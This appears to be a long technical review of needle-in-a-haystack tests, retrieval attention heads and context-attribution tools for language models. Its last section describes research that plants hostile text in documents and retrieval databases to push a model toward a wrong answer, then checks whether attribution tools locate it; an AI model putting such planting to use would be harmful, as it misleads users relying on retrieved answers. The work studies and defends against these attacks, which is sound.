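A year earlier, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA had already used competing needles in *RULER*. They built every needle from one template, "One of the special magic numbers for {word} is: {number}", and asked the model for the number that belongs to one of the words. The multi-key version of the task places the target in Graham's essays along with three more needles that have other words and numbers. In a harder version, the haystack consists entirely of such needles. The hardest version replaces both the word and the number with long random codes.

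Because the four needles share a template, none stands out from the other three, but all four stand out from Graham's prose when the haystack is his essays. The prompt also begins with a statement that special magic numbers are hidden in the text. A detector of odd sentences could narrow a context of any length to four candidates and then guess correctly 25% of the time. When the haystack contains only needles, no sentence stands out, and the same detector would do no better than picking a sentence at random.

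A word search can still find the target in both versions, because the question names the key, so the target shares one more word with the question than any distractor does. RULER's distractors thus control for how odd a sentence looks but not for literal matching, whereas three of Chroma's four distractors would mislead a simple count of words shared with the question.

Models can still fail on RULER's distractors. Yi-34B had perfect scores on the single-needle test up to 128,000 tokens, but Hsieh and colleagues report that its score dropped by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when the haystack was made of needles. Yi often returned a number from a needle close to the target, which they interpret as finding roughly the right part of the text without matching the exact key.

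This qualifies what the NoLiMa experiments suggested about literal matches. The key in the question matches the key in the target exactly, but the other words of the template match every sentence in the haystack. A needle may be easy to find because hardly any other sentence matches the question, even in part. However, the evidence is old and comes from one model. In the same study, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 94.4% over all 13 RULER tasks at 128,000 tokens, so at least one model of that time performed well with competing needles at that length.

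RULER also includes a question-answering task that inserts the paragraph with the answer among other paragraphs from the same dataset, so its format and style match its surroundings. Yi's accuracy on this task fell towards the level it reached with no context. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a natural question matches a relevant paragraph only loosely, whereas the model can locate a key exactly.

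### What distractors add to a test of a tool

In a single-needle test, every other sentence is a wrong answer, but nearly all are easy to reject. A distractor is a wrong span that has the same surface cues as the needle and that the tester also labels in advance. If a tool scores the needle above a distractor that matches it in topic, style and poor fit with the surrounding text, those cues cannot explain the difference.

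Including distractors is not enough if the tester keeps the usual measure. Suppose a context has 1,000 sentences: a needle about writing advice, four distractors on the same subject, and 995 sentences from scientific papers. A detector of off-topic sentences puts the five sentences about writing first, in random order. The needle then ranks above all 995 sentences from the papers and, on average, above two of the four distractors:

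AUROC = (995 + 2) ÷ 999 ≈ 0.998

The detector's first choice is right only one time in five, but its score looks almost perfect. If the tester compares the needle only with the four distractors, the AUROC is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, the same as guessing.

When the model answers correctly, even a good score on this narrower comparison is weak evidence about the model's internals. A second language model that read the context and the question carefully would also choose the needle over the distractors, without access to the first model's activations. Wrong answers are more informative. Each of Chroma's distractors gives different advice, so a wrong answer usually reveals its source. If a model replies that the best advice was to write each essay in three styles, a tool that tracks what the model used should point to the high-school sentence. If the tool points to the needle, it has found the sentence that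 answers the question but has not explained the model's output. Deleting the high-school sentence and running the model again would test whether the answer depended on it.

However, a baseline that saw the model's reply could search the context for "three different styles" and find the high-school sentence without any access to the model. Distractors that gave the same advice as the needle would prevent this, but the tester could then no longer tell from the answer which sentence the model had used and would need ablation to find out.

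Abstentions are harder to grade. When Claude Opus 4 replies that the text contains no answer, the needle may not have affected the reply, or the model may have found both the needle and the distractors and been unable to decide between them. In the second case, all of them contributed to the reply. Marking the needle as the correct span would therefore be a guess, and it is safer to set these cases aside unless ablation has shown which sentences affected the reply.

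The tester also has to check that the distractors have the needle's surface cues. Chroma's distractors have only some of them. Three of the four mention writing each essay in some number of styles, and use "advice" and "got" where the needle has "tip" and "received". A probe trained on these sentences could learn that "styles" marks a wrong answer. RULER's template avoids this problem because its needles differ only in their keys and values. It also lets a tester turn any distractor into the target by changing the question. Similarly, asking for the *worst* advice from the college classmate would make Chroma's second distractor the evidence span without changing the context. A detector that ignores the question would then give every sentence the same score as before.

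### The topic of the haystack

Chroma tested whether a needle is easier to find when its topic differs from that of the haystack. It put needles about reranking and needles about writing advice into both Graham's essays and the scientific papers. In the essays, models did significantly better with the reranking needles, which are off-topic there. In the papers, where the writing-advice needles are off-topic, models did about equally well with both sets.

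At first sight, this looks like an effect in one haystack and none in the other. But the two sets of needles may differ in difficulty, whatever the haystack. Let *a* be the advantage that the reranking needles have in themselves, and let *f* be the benefit a needle gets from being off-topic. If the two simply add up, the difference between the sets (reranking minus writing advice) is

in the essays: *a* + *f*

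in the papers: *a* − *f*

Chroma found that the first difference was large and the second was close to zero. That would follow if *a* and *f* were about equal and both positive. On this reading, poor fit helps in both haystacks, but in the papers the reranking needles are easier, which offsets the effect. The reranking needles also tend to be more similar to their question, which is some independent reason to think they are easier.

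Chroma notes that models did exceptionally well on needles about reranking placed in essays, compared with the other three combinations. An equally good reading is that technical vocabulary may be unusually conspicuous in personal essays, while a personal remark is less conspicuous among scientific papers, and being off-topic has no general benefit. Chroma's measure of how well needles fit the haystack does not help decide between the two readings. The average similarity to the haystack differs between the two needle sets by 0.16 in the essays and by 0.26 in the papers. If conspicuousness followed this measure and the two sets were equally difficult, the larger effect should have appeared in the papers.

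Chroma cautions that two topics are too few for a general conclusion. The eight needles in each set do not make up for this, because they all answer the same question on the same theme and are more like rewordings of one case than separate cases. Besides topic, the essay and scientific-paper haystacks differ in vocabulary and style, either of which could affect how easily a model finds an inserted sentence.

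An on-topic haystack makes a needle less conspicuous, but it also contains more sentences that resemble the needle and compete with it. The check for existing answers ruled out only passages that answered the question, so Graham's essays may still contain near-answers that act as natural distractors for the writing-advice needles. A low score there could come from these distractors rather than from how well the needle blends in. To separate the two effects, a tester would need to use many topics, place each needle in several haystacks, and keep the number of closely related sentences the same.

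### The order of the sentences

Chroma compared the original haystacks with versions in which it had shuffled the sentences. Averaged over the 18 models, scores were higher in the shuffled haystacks for every combination of needles and haystack. One would expect the opposite, because a needle interrupts a coherent essay and should therefore be easier to find there than among sentences in random order.

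Models answered more questions correctly when the haystack's sentences were shuffled. In a shuffled haystack, almost no sentence follows from the one before, so interrupting the text hardly makes the needle stand out. This is a reason not to treat a model's accuracy as a measure of how conspicuous the needle is. Chroma suggests that the structure of the text may influence how models apply attention, but it did not examine the internal workings of any model.

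Shuffling the haystack is useful for testing a tool because it removes one cue the tool might exploit. It also seems to make the model's task easier, so the tester still gets plenty of correct answers to explain. But it doesn't change the needle's topic or remove the words it shares with the question, and a shuffled haystack doesn't resemble any document people would want to use a tool on.

### Out-of-place needles that the model finds but does not use

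A model has to do two things to pass a needle test, and poor fit may affect them in opposite directions:

P(correct answer) = P(finds the needle) × P(relies on it, having found it)

An out-of-place sentence may be easier to find and also easier to distrust. Two observations from Anthropic illustrate the two factors.

Claude 3 Opus commented that the pizza needle seemed planted. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* prints the whole reply, in which the model ends by noting that the documents contain nothing else about pizza toppings. Anthropic saw such comments "in certain instances" and warns that the test's contrived nature could become a limitation as models improve.

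In this case, the model gave the answer despite the poor fit. Across 30 different needles and two haystacks (Graham's essays and a mix of Wikipedia articles with legal, financial and medical documents), Opus retrieved the needle 99.4% of the time. But Anthropic ended the prompt with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the documents:" to reduce refusals, so the high score is poor evidence of how often Opus would rely on an out-of-place sentence without that line.

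The second observation is that Claude 2.1 often refused to answer from the San Francisco needle, and starting its reply with a nearly identical phrase largely fixed this. The phrase raised its score from 27% to 98%. If the 98% score estimates how often the model could find the needle, then without the phrase it relied on the needle in only about 28% of the cases in which it found it (0.27 ÷ 0.98). This is a rough estimate, because a phrase that calls for the most relevant sentence may also help the model search. The phrase also worked on other needles. Claude 2.1 averaged 94.5% with it on the 30 needles in the Claude 3 model card.

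Anthropic's comparison with a sentence that Graham wrote contains a small inconsistency. Anthropic first reports correct answers to the Yahoo question at every position, but then says the added phrase improved accuracy on this question too, to 90–95%. If accuracy improved, the original result cannot have been perfect. Claude 2.1 may well be more reluctant to answer from out-of-place sentences, as Anthropic concludes, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

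Reluctance might also explain Chroma's result with shuffled sentences. An inserted sentence looks out of place in a coherent essay, but less so in a shuffled text, where no sentence fits better than any other. A model that tends not to answer from out-of-place sentences would then be more likely to use the needle in the shuffled text. This is speculation, but one could easily test it by running the original and shuffled haystacks again with Anthropic's phrase at the start of the reply. If reluctance is the cause, the performance gap between them should shrink.

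Models can also refuse to use a needle that fits its haystack. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts consistent with the story into Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*. They asked the same questions with a standard prompt and with one that told the model to say it did not know when the answer was not in the text. The table gives accuracy on facts stated word for word, at each model's maximum context length.

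| Model | Context length | Standard prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 175,000 | 68% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 97% |

Only ChatGPT-5-mini lost much accuracy, but the share of its answers free of fabrication rose from 73% to 90%. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute the lost accuracy to excessive refusals. They did not vary how well the facts fit the novel, and a paragraph of new facts can interrupt a scene even when it names the right characters. Still, these needles are far less out of place than a sentence about a sandwich in an essay about startups, so a refusal alone does not show that the needle looked planted.

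Prompts that switch a refusal on or off could help test attribution tools. The needle and its surroundings stay the same, so a detector that scores the haystack's sentences by salience will give the needle the same score under both prompts. A tool that tracks which sentences the model uses should give the needle a higher score when the model answers from it. The tester would first have to check by ablation that the refusal did not depend on the needle, since Claude 2.1's refusal about the invented holiday, for example, clearly referred to the inserted sentence. Claude 2.1 and ChatGPT-5-mini are closed models, so testing a tool that reads activations would require an open model that refuses in the same way.

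## Attention heads identified with needles

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used needle tests to look for the parts of a model that find the needle. They reported that a small share of the model's attention heads copy tokens from the needle into the answer, and called them retrieval heads. Later studies have reused their score for identifying these heads or their kind of needle, so how a needle stands out could affect which heads researchers hold responsible for retrieval in general.

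### A score for copying

To score a head, the tester runs a needle test and, for each token the model writes, looks up which token in the context gets the most attention from the head. The head earns credit if that token lies inside the needle and is also the token the model is writing at that step. With k as the set of the needle's tokens and g as the set of tokens for which the head earned credit,

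retrieval score = |g ∩ k| ÷ |k|

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 context lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten depths. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads passed, and between 45% and 73% scored zero.

The researchers then masked (disabled) heads and tested the models on new needles. Masking the 50 top-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50, while masking random heads lowered it much less. A Llama 2 model with its top retrieval heads masked still wrote fluent sentences but answered the San Francisco question by recommending the beach. When fewer heads were masked, models often gave only part of the answer, such as mentioning the sandwich but not Dolores Park.

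This result was striking in 2024 because it traced a whole model's behaviour to a few dozen components. Some evidence suggests that these heads also matter outside needle tests. *From Interpretability to Performance* describes training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its normal replies to those it wrote with its retrieval heads masked. The model's average on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128,000 tokens. Training with replies written while the same number of other heads were masked gave 47.2, so about a third of the gain did not depend on choosing retrieval heads. On Qwen3-8B, the gain at that length was 0.9 points, and masking heads at random did slightly better.

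The score counts only literal copying. With NoLiMa's needle about Yuki and the Semper Opera House, a head that attends to "Opera House" while the model writes "Yuki" gets no credit, however much it contributed to the answer, because the tokens differ. A head that helps the model paraphrase or translate the needle also gets no credit.

Even for literal copying, the score does not distinguish finding the needle from continuing to copy it. Once the model has written "eat a", an induction head can match those words in the needle and attend to "sandwich" without using the question. A head that copies the last nine tokens of a ten-token needle would score 0.9 even if it played no part in finding the first. Wu and colleagues regard retrieval heads as distinct from induction heads because retrieval heads redirect information according to the context, but both kinds would earn credit under the formula.

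The matching requirement gives some protection against heads that merely respond to odd text. A head that attended to the same conspicuous needle token at every step would get credit only when the model wrote that token, so it would score 1/|k|. That is 0.1 for a ten-token needle, which is right at the threshold, and about 0.05 for a needle as long as Kamradt's. A head has to follow the needle token by token to score much higher.

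However, the requirement does not restrict how the model finds the needle. Wu and colleagues checked that the models could not answer from memory, and they deliberately chose needles that were unrelated to the haystack and so fit poorly in it. If a model located such a needle with heads that respond to repeated names or to out-of-place sentences, masking those heads would lower its score as much as masking heads that respond to meaning. The masking result shows that the model needs these heads to pass the test, but not what the heads respond to.

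Wu and colleagues also tested retrieval heads on questions that GPT-4 wrote about paragraphs from recent news articles. Masking these heads lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1%. Masking random heads had no significant effect. These answers also came directly from the text, so the experiment extends the finding to less artificial passages but not to answers the model can't copy.

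### Random codes as needles

Some studies from 2026 still use short needles containing a random string to identify heads. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* uses "The magic word is [UUID]". Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, inserted "The secret passphrase is CODE" into public-domain books, with CODE replaced by five random letters and digits. The random strings rule out memorised answers but are conspicuous, and each needle also contains four of the five words in its question ("What is the magic word?" and "What is the secret passphrase?").

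Bayram's detection method is more exposed to this confound than the original score. It checks only how often the token a head attends to most, at the point where the answer begins, is in the needle. That token need not match the one the model writes, so a head that responded to any unusual string would pass. In OLMo-2-7B, 87 heads passed. Masking them reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. The heads that passed are therefore necessary for the passphrase task, but if the model finds the passphrase partly because it looks odd, some of them may detect odd strings.

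Bayram also tried a stricter detector, based on attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. Of the heads that either detector identified, both identified 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2 (Jaccard similarity). The set of heads therefore depended on the detector, even with the same model and kind of needle. Bayram's main conclusions, which concern how models encode position, held under both detectors.

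The list of retrieval heads also changes from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* applies the criterion of Wu and colleagues to each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads met it at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads met it at least once. The sets of heads that met it at consecutive steps had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.28. Some of this turnover may come from the all-or-nothing criterion, since a small shift in attention can change which token a head attends to most. Still, a fixed list of retrieval heads is an average over many steps, and when the answer is a random code, the model spends most of those steps copying characters it could not have predicted.

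### Attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement that a head copy anything. They measured attention while the model reads the question, before it writes an answer. For a question q and the document d that contains the evidence (the gold document), a head's score is

QRscore = (1 ÷ |q|) × Σ A(t → s), summed over every token t in q and every token s in d

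where A(t → s) is the attention weight from t to s. This is the average share of attention that the question's tokens give to the gold document. The researchers averaged it over 70 questions about long chat histories from a benchmark called LongMemEval, and named the top-scoring heads QRHeads.

On Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 QRHeads were also among the top 32 heads by copying score. Masking the 32 QRHeads made the model fail Kamradt's test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads had a much smaller effect. Many of the heads that mattered most were therefore outside the copying score's top 32, even though the score is defined on this kind of test. On Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between masking the two sets was clear with 16 heads and narrower with 32. The QRHeads may locate the needle and the copying heads may depend on them, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they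 cannot fully explain the mechanism.

Because the new score does not require copying, a head can score well by connecting a question with a passage that answers it in other words, but also by merely matching words. Suppose a head only attends to earlier occurrences of the current word. If each word is one token, the San Francisco question has ten tokens. If "San" and "Francisco" appear only in the needle and the question, all the head's attention from those two tokens goes to the needle, and the head scores at least 0.2. A head that spread its attention evenly over a context of 10,000 tokens would score 0.002 for a 20-token needle. The word-matching head scores a hundred times higher, although it would be useless for the question about Dresden.

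Zhang and colleagues did not test how much their score depends on shared wording, but their retrieval results give some indication. They ranked the passages of each chat history by the attention from 16 QRHeads, and with Llama-3.1-8B the top five passages contained 85.6% of the evidence. Stella, an embedding model, reached 63.9%, and BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight, reached 57.5%. Given BM25's score, heads that only match words would do fairly well on this benchmark. But the QRHeads did much better than both baselines, which would be hard to do by matching words alone.

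Sixteen heads chosen at random reached 59.8%, slightly more than BM25. High recall is therefore weak evidence that a particular set of heads is special. The fair comparison is with the random heads, which the selected heads beat by about 26 points. It would be more informative to calculate the scores separately for questions that share many words with their evidence and questions that share few. If the same heads scored highest in both groups, shared wording could not be the main reason for their scores.

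The ranking method controls for another kind of salience. The researchers subtracted the attention each passage received when they replaced the question with "N/A". This removes the advantage of a passage that attracts attention whatever the question is, for example because it contains a strange string. It does not remove the advantage of sharing words with the question, because those words attract extra attention only when the real question is present. The formula for choosing the heads has no such subtraction, so a head that always attended to conspicuous passages could still get a high QRscore if the gold documents were conspicuous. This is less of a risk with chat histories than with needles.

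### Where a head reads and what it writes

The copying score and QRscore both depend on attention weights. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) argue in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that these weights describe only half of what an attention head does. The QK (query-key) circuit sets the attention weights, which determine where the head reads. The OV (output-value) circuit determines what the head writes by converting the activations at each of those positions into a vector and adding it to the model's running total. Two heads with identical attention weights can therefore write entirely different vectors.

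A head that copies literally attends to a token such as "sandwich" and makes that same token more likely, so knowing where it attends is enough to know which token it promotes. Gema and colleagues show that if a head copies this way and concentrates its attention on one token, the copying score is a simplified version of their own.

Their method, called LOCOS, measures how far each head pushes the model towards the correct answer. Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Each token y has a vector u, and the part of the model's final activations that points along u raises the logit of y. The contribution of position j through a given head is

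φⱼ = αⱼ × (u · W vⱼ)

where αⱼ is the attention weight on position j, vⱼ is the value vector that the head computes from the activations there, and W is the matrix that converts it into the head's output. The first factor describes reading and the second describes writing.

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for two heads that both read "Eiffel Tower" in a needle when the correct answer is "Yuki". Head A gives the words an attention weight of 0.30, but its output has no component in the direction of "Yuki", so φ is about 0. Head B gives them a weight of only 0.08 but contributes 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". A method that ranks heads by attention picks head A, while LOCOS picks head B.

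A head might also push towards "Yuki" from every position in the text, for instance because it favours names in general. To exclude such heads, LOCOS compares the needle with the rest of the context. For a needle of n tokens in a context of N tokens,

Φ⁺ = Σ φⱼ over the needle

Φ⁻ = [n ÷ (N − n)] × Σ φⱼ over all other positions

and the head's score is the average of Φ⁺ − Φ⁻ over all the answer tokens that the model gets right. In another invented example, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token context contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. Scaled down to 12 tokens, the second figure becomes 0.23, and the difference is 4.47. The rest of the text has contributed about twelve times as much as the needle in total, but the needle has contributed about twenty times as much per token. A high LOCOS score thus means that the push towards the answer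 is concentrated in the needle, and most of it may still come from elsewhere.

### Disabling the heads that LOCOS finds

Gema and colleagues identified heads using one-hop questions from NoLiMa in contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They then disabled heads on 800 other NoLiMa tests. To disable a head, they replaced its query vector, which determines what it attends to, with an average over 50 tests, rather than setting the head's output to zero. The head then spread its attention roughly evenly, whatever the text contained. They scored replies by ROUGE-L, which here measures how much of the correct answer appears in the reply in the right order.

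Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all heads intact. The table shows its score after the researchers disabled 50 heads selected by each method, except that for random heads it shows the range of scores over several numbers of disabled heads.

| Method of choosing the heads | Needles used for choosing | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | NoLiMa | 0.000 |
| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | NoLiMa | 0.148 |
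| Copying score | Kamradt's test | 0.292 |
| Copying score | NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Random | none | 0.358 to 0.402 |

With the 50 LOCOS heads disabled, the model never gave the right name. With the 50 heads identified using literal needles disabled instead, it kept almost three quarters of its original score. The heads that look most important on Kamradt's test therefore matter much less than the LOCOS heads when the question and the needle use different words. Disabling 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models studied (three from Qwen3, two from Gemma-3, and OLMo-3.1-32B) and to about 0.1 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B.

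The second row of the table isolates the effect of what heads write by using the same contrast as LOCOS, but with the plain attention weight in place of φ. On the same NoLiMa needles, switching from the copying score to this attention contrast lowered the result from 0.337 to 0.148, and also accounting for what heads write lowered it to zero. More than half of the improvement over the copying score therefore came from dropping the requirement that the attended token match the answer, rather than from the OV circuit.

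Results on other models were mixed. LOCOS, which takes into account what heads write, did much better than plain attention on Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346) and also did better on Gemma-3-12B. The two methods performed about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, plain attention was better when the researchers disabled 20 or 50 heads. Disabling the 20 heads it chose lowered the score to 0.118, against 0.369 for LOCOS. Gema and colleagues conclude that measuring what heads write mainly makes the method more reliable across models, which is a weaker claim than saying that attention weights are uninformative.

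They also considered whether the result is circular. LOCOS selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so disabling them would lower that logit even if they had nothing to do with retrieval. As a control, they disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, and performance hardly changed. They describe these as heads that raise the answer's logit mainly by attending to text outside the needle. But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the answer's logit when it attends to the needle, as they note in their appendix, and one would not expect disabling such a head to hurt performance. The control would be stronger if it included only heads with a large positive total contribution to the answer's logit.

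A second set of controls is more convincing. With the LOCOS heads disabled, the models did about as well as before at naming the country a city belongs to, answering popular trivia questions and doing simple arithmetic. So the drop in performance on NoLiMa does not come from general damage to the model.

### How far the result carries over

Gema and colleagues also disabled the top 50 heads on two benchmarks they had not used to choose them. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and the version of BABILong they used tests whether a model can track where an object is as characters in a story carry it around. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. With random heads disabled, it stayed within 0.05 of its normal level.

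Results for the other models were weaker. Disabling the LOCOS heads did the most damage in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads found on literal needles did more damage to both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues suggest that multi-hop questions need both literal and non-literal retrieval. This is plausible because a question about several paragraphs usually repeats at least one name from them. On BABILong, disabling the literal heads slightly raised accuracy in three models. Which set of heads matters more depends on both the model and the task, so a study that used only one of the two benchmarks could have reached either conclusion.

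It is also uncertain which individual heads retrieve the needle. The researchers compared LOCOS with activation patching on two models. They ran each model once with the needle and once with the needle removed or scrambled, then copied a single head's activations from the first run into the second and measured how much the correct name's score rose relative to that of the strongest alternative. Unlike LOCOS, patching accounts for everything that later layers do with the head's output. The two methods agreed on only 2 of their top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 of 10 in Gemma-3-12B.

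The two methods could both be right despite their low agreement. If several heads do the same thing, restoring one may change little, even though disabling all of them severely harms performance. Gema and colleagues therefore describe the LOCOS heads as collectively important and caution against treating each one as essential. The low agreement is still a problem for a tool that highlights single heads, because two reasonable definitions of an important head give largely different lists.

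### What is non-literal about these heads?

In NoLiMa, the link between question and needle is non-literal, but the needle contains the answer, a character's name. Once a model has made the link, it can copy the name, such as "Yuki", from the needle. Gema and colleagues instead describe NoLiMa as a benchmark whose answer may share no words with the needle.

The head with the highest copying score got 0.97 on Kamradt's test but only 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues say the score drops because the needle token a head attends to rarely matches the answer. The scoring formula could also explain part of the drop, because the model recites most of the needle on Kamradt's test but only needs to give a name on NoLiMa. If the researchers kept the original denominator, a head that perfectly copied a one-token name from a 12-token needle would score 1/12, or about 0.08.

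The head that reads "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki" may only be copying the name. When the name comes first, the activations at the landmark may already include it, as Modarressi and colleagues suggested, so no head would have to turn the idea of a tower into the idea of a person. One could test this by summing φ separately over the tokens of the name and the tokens of the landmark, and comparing needles in which the name comes first with needles in which it comes last.

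LOCOS may also miss the heads that make the connection. It measures a head's direct contribution to the answer, and a head that links Dresden to the opera house might write nothing in the direction of "Yuki" and only help a later head attend to the right place. LOCOS would then mostly find heads that output the name after others have located the sentence. Two findings fit this reading. The top LOCOS heads are in late layers in all three Qwen3 models and in Gemma-3-27B. In five of the six models, disabling heads that LOCOS had chosen on NoLiMa also lowered scores on Kamradt's test, though less steeply.

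However, activation patching, which can detect indirect effects, also placed most of its top heads in the upper layers of the two models compared. A version of LOCOS with a learned correction for later layers gave a similar pattern on Gemma-3-27B, adding only two early heads. But patching restores one head at a time and the correction is linear, so both might miss a group of early heads that work together.

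The correct name occurs nowhere else in a NoLiMa haystack, so a head that copies it almost certainly copies it from the needle. Comparing the needle with the haystack therefore partly means comparing text that contains the name with text that doesn't. Adding a distractor about another person would not fix this by itself, because φ measures only how strongly a head pushes towards the correct name. A head that copied every name in the context would still get a full score for "Yuki". To distinguish it from a head that selects the right person, the tester would also have to measure how strongly each head pushes towards the wrong names.

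### What a bright needle on an attention map shows

An attention map plots attention weights as colours, usually with one row for each token the model generates and one column for each token in the context. In needle tests, some heads produce a bright band at the needle's position, which is good evidence that they read the needle. In a 3,000-token context, equal attention would give each token a weight of about 0.0003, so a weight of 0.30 is nearly a thousand times higher and unlikely to be an accident.

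Brightness does not show that a head affects the answer. Head A in the example would be the brightest on the map but contribute nothing. A researcher can calculate φ to find out what a head writes, and disable the head to find out whether the answer depends on it. However, in most of the models that Gema and colleagues tested, the heads that attended most to the needle, relative to the rest of the text, did matter as a group, so a bright band is a reasonable way to choose which heads to investigate first.

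A needle that receives little attention on a map is even harder to interpret. Maps often show attention only while the model generates its answer, but the model may have found the relevant information earlier, while processing the question. The small overlap between QRHeads and copying heads, 8 out of 32, suggests that different heads are active at the two stages, although it may also reflect the different texts researchers used to find them. If the heads do differ, a map that covers only the answer stage could miss the ones that located the evidence.

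A map also does not show why a head attends to the needle. Heads that match the words "San Francisco", heads that respond to strange codes and heads that detect an answer would all produce the same bright band. φ is calculated from the attention weights, so it does not show what caused them either. Changing the question can separate some of these cases. If the needle stays equally bright when the question is "N/A", the head is responding to the needle itself or to its place in the text. If the band disappears, the head depends on the question, but it may still depend only on the question's words. The direct questions about the Semper Opera House and the indirect ones about Dresden share a needle and an answer, so a head that attends to the needle only when the question names the opera house is matching words.

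## Attribution tools tested on inserted text

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that cause a model to write a statement from passages that support it. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, the passage caused the statement but doesn't support it. ContextCite and the other tools compared here are designed to find causes.

### How the tools score a passage

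Let p(S) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when the context contains only the passages in S, and let T be the full set of passages. The two simplest scores for a passage i are

leave-one-out = p(T) − p(T without i)

single-text contribution = p(i alone)

Leave-one-out measures how much the answer depends on a passage when everything else is still in the context. Single-text contribution measures whether the passage could produce the answer by itself. Shapley values are a compromise between the two. They average the increase in p from adding passage i over every order in which one could add the passages to an empty context. There are far too many orders to try, so tools sample some at random.

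ContextCite builds random contexts in which each passage has an even chance of being left out, and records the probability of the original answer in each. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the log-odds of the answer from which passages are present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Each passage's weight is its score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that this works because a model often relies on only a few passages, so ContextCite can work with fewer random contexts than there are passages. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 contexts were enough for 98 sentences.

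*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a search to save time on long contexts. It divides the context into groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the highest-scoring few, splits each in half, and repeats until each group is a single passage. It runs the search with leave-one-out, single-text contribution and Shapley values, and gives each passage the highest of its three scores. For the Shapley values, it averages only the largest 20% of the increases from adding a passage to others, because some passages matter only in combination. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" helps to show that Alice is taller than Charlie only if the context also says that Bob is taller than Charlie.

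*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a later tool from the same group at Penn State, uses attention instead of deletion. It averages the attention from the answer to each token over all heads and layers. A passage's score is the average for the five tokens in it that receive the most attention, because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops. It repeats this for 30 random subsamples of the context, each with 40% of the passages, and averages the results.

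### Two passages with the same information

Suppose a model correctly answers that a bridge opened in 1931. Passage A gives the date, passage B gives it in other words, and passage C is about something else. In this invented example, the probability of the answer is 0.02 without A and B, 0.90 with either of them, and 0.92 with both. C does not change these probabilities. When producing the answer, the model places 30% of its attention on A, 30% on B, 5% on C, and the rest on the question and other text.

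| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Single-text contribution | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| ContextCite (log-odds, no penalty) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B low scores, while attention makes both look important. The low scores are correct for what leave-one-out measures, because the model still gives the same answer when only one of them is removed. Attention shows that the model read both passages, but not that either one changed the answer. In a context of two hundred passages, small random changes in the probability could easily hide a difference of 0.02, and leave-one-out would then miss both A and B.

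Duplicates also split attention between them. Wang, Geng and colleagues prove that the weight a head can give any one of m similar tokens has an upper limit, which approaches 1/m as the tokens become identical. They subsample for this reason. In the example, removing B raises A's weight from 0.30 to 0.43. In a single head, C's weight would rise in the same proportion, so the ranking would not change. Any benefit would have to come from averaging over many heads, because A and B split attention mainly in the heads that attend to them, while C may get its attention from other heads.

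### Results on planted text

The researchers at Penn State studied attacks in which someone hides text in a document to make a model give a wrong answer. They tested both tools by planting such text themselves, much as one inserts needles in a long-context test.

Wang, Zou and colleagues used 100 documents each from NarrativeQA (stories), MuSiQue (Wikipedia paragraphs) and QMSum (meeting transcripts). Average document length in these datasets ranges from 10,600 to 18,400 words. They used GPT-3.5 to generate a wrong answer to each document's question, then picked five random places in the document to insert a text meant to elicit that answer. They split the document into 100-word passages and had each tool select five. A selected passage counted as correct if it contained any part of an inserted text.

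Their other tests used NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, three question-answering datasets with databases of millions of passages. For each question, they planted five passages in the database and gave the model the 50 passages that a search retrieved. Wang, Geng and colleagues reused the planted long documents and ran the same kind of attack on the three databases.

The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first number is precision, the share of selected passages that were planted, and the second is recall, the share of planted passages that the tool selected. AT2, the tool from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns how much weight to give each attention head. For self-citation, the researchers asked the model which passages had led to the answer.

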